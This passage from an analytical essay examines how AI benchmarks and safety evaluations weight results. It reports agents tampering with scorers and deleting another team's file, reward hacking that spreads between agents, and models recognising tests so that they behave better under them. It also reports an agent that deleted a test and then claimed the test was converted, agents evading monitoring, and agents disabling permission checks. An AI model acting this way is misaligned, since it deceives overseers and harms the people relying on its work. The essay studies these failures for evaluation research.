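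The kind of task had a larger effect on the ranking. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, Gemini 4 Hydrogen answered all sixteen correctly in 93% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 in 83%. On visual tasks, Hydrogen did so in 48% of families and Fable in 62%. Fable ranks higher overall partly because 51 of the 136 families (37.5%) are visual. A company working only with text would have no reason to use that weighting. The two models' error margins overlap in both categories, but a paired comparison on the same questions might show a difference.

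GPT-6.2 Astra leads or ties for the lead in all four categories of task, so it ranks first however the categories are weighted. But that holds only at its highest setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. At the low setting, its score for all sixteen tasks falls from 92.4% to 74.3%, behind Gemini 4 Neon at 86.8% and GPT-6 Astra at 80.9%. The settings are hard to compare between models. Neon used an average of 787 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning at its low setting, while GPT-6.2 Astra used 204 at its highest, although companies count these tokens differently. Published scores should therefore include the setting as well as the model's name.

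The scores also don't show how often these models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of older models had failed it. The panel grew to seven models, with three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share some weaknesses with their predecessors, this selection would favour OpenAI's models, which took five of the first eight places.

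Still, in 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise, which hints at what the undisclosed training data contained. Familiar material usually inflates test scores through leakage, but here it led the models to wrong answers.

### Cheating rates and their weights

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary to reach a goal (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

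The rates range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are both at 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus. The two ends of the ranking are clearly separated, but the order of many neighbouring models is uncertain.

Each rate is a mean over 25 scenarios, apparently with equal weights. The scenarios come from 11 software environments, and 25 doesn't divide evenly by 11, so some environments must count more than others, which is the same problem as with the three laboratories.

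Because the scenarios are weighted equally, the mean limits how high the rate can be in any one of them. The 25 rates for GPT-6.2 Astra add up to 25 × 0.8%, or 20%, so it can't have cheated in more than a fifth of its runs on any scenario. For Claude Fable 5.2 the sum is 102.5%, so it could have cheated in every run of one scenario and almost never in the others. That would matter a great deal to a company whose work resembled that scenario. Faisal says Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment. Such a company should check them before relying on the mean.

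The ranking of models also depends on the kind of test. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A buyer whose agent will read emails from strangers may therefore prefer a different model than a buyer whose agent will only edit the company's own files.

To find out what makes agents cheat, researchers have to change one condition at a time. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) varied scale by giving 13 models both separate tasks and chains of tasks, using chain length as a proxy for longer work. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants, so a low rate on easy tasks is limited evidence about difficult ones.

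The environment also affected how often models took shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple measures to block shortcuts lowered that rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, without reducing task success. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. A company may therefore gain as much from securing its software as from switching models.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed the context by letting agents see one another's work. The 17 experiments involved six models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record of earlier work. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

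Such effects are hard to capture with fixed weights. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a tenth of agents have a cheating neighbour, the overall rate is 0.1 × 44% + 0.9 × 2%, or 6.2%. But the share of agents with a cheating neighbour depends on how readily the agents cheat, so two models in the same job would face different mixes of cases. No single set of frequencies therefore gives the expected loss for both. The developer would have to test each model in whole teams and use the team's rate of cheating as the readout.

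### Three pass marks for steering

Safety evaluations can also use minimum requirements in place of a mean. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, do so for steering, a way of changing a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A steering method adds a fixed vector to the model's internal values as it runs:

h_steered = h + αv

Here h is the list of internal values at one layer of the network, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. For instance, the vector might make the model more likely to refuse requests. Ding and colleagues choose α on separate data and then keep it fixed, because a company wouldn't adjust it for every new kind of input.

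They set pass marks for three things:

- Control: on ordinary inputs, the steered model reliably gives the intended kind of answer, and does so more often than without steering.
- Usefulness: it still does well on general tests of knowledge and reading.
- Robustness: the control survives changes to the input, such as role-play instructions or Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols.

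Ding and colleagues report whether every method passes on control, usefulness and robustness, even if it fails on one of them. In their comparison of two steering methods, CAA and ITI, on four models, all eight combinations failed on control, so stopping at the first failure would have left the other results unknown. The four combinations with CAA passed on usefulness, and one of these, CAA on Gemma-7B, also passed on robustness.

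That single pass is less impressive than it looks. Robustness here means the average probability of the intended answer on altered inputs, divided by the same probability on ordinary inputs. The worst type of alteration decides the outcome. These are three of the eight combinations:

| Steering method and model | Probability, ordinary inputs | Probability, Base64 | Mean ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
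| CAA, Gemma-7B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.951 | 0.828 |
| CAA, Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.920 | 0.662 |
| ITI, Llama-2-13B | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.976 | 0.653 |

ITI on Llama-2-13B has the highest mean ratio of the eight combinations, but CAA on Gemma-7B has the highest worst-case ratio, so which one ranks first depends on the measure used. With Base64, all eight end up between 0.46 and 0.51, so the ratios differ mainly because the starting points do. CAA on Gemma-7B had the lowest starting point and passed largely because it had little control to lose. The stability score for driving models has the same weakness.

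Ding and colleagues publish the probabilities beside the verdicts, which lets readers notice this. They used small models from 2023 and 2024, so their results are only weak evidence about how well steering works on current systems.

### When a model recognises the test

Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and notes that a model may seem to complete a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the task. Safety scores have a related problem, because a model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in use.

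In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to report full results from one set of safety tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. It explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the tests were variants of three extreme situations, including one meant to elicit blackmail, and that the model often said it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised many tests without saying so. Adding more variants would hardly have helped, because they would have come from the same three situations. The issue has persisted in later models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's March 2026 analysis of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6.

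The effect on a weighted score is easy to write down. Suppose a model recognises a share q_k of the tests on axis k. Let T_k be its risk on those tests and U_k its risk on the tests it doesn't recognise, which should be closer to its risk in use. Then:

Measured risk on axis k = q_k T_k + (1 − q_k) U_k

If the model never cheats on a test it recognises, T_k is zero and the measured risk is (1 − q_k) U_k. Recognition then shrinks the loss on an axis just as a change of units would, except that q_k may differ between models, and then no common set of weights can correct for it. Here is an invented example:

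| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate on tests it doesn't recognise | 20% | 5% |
| Share of tests it recognises | 90% | 20% |
| Measured cheating rate | 2% | 4% |

If the figures are similar on every axis, model A ranks higher under any weights, although it would cheat four times as often in use. An estimate of q_k doesn't help much when recognition is common, because a small error in it greatly changes the implied rate of cheating. A measured rate of 2% implies a true rate of 20% if the model recognises 90% of the tests, and 40% if it recognises 95%. Counting the times a model mentions being tested gives only a lower limit on q_k. Tests may also overstate cheating, if a model treats an obviously artificial task as a game in which cheating does no harm.

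A more direct approach is to measure behaviour in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and then reported that the tests were converted.

Rates like these can show that a weighted score is wrong, but not why. Suppose a model misrepresents its success in 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.8% and 1% of test runs on four axes, and in 2% of comparable real sessions. A weighted mean can't exceed its largest component, so no choice of weights would have predicted the 2%. The model may have recognised the tests, or the tests may have lacked a kind of case that is common in practice. In either case, the developer needs different tests.

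Measurements from real use must count the same thing as the tests they are compared with. Anthropic reports that, in internal use, its monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards or starting other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). This figure can't be compared directly with Zhang's 2%, because a session may contain hundreds of completions. With 200 per session and incidents spread at random, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 2% of sessions. The two figures also cover different behaviours and users, and monitoring counts only the incidents it detects, so a model that hides its cheating well would again get too good a score.
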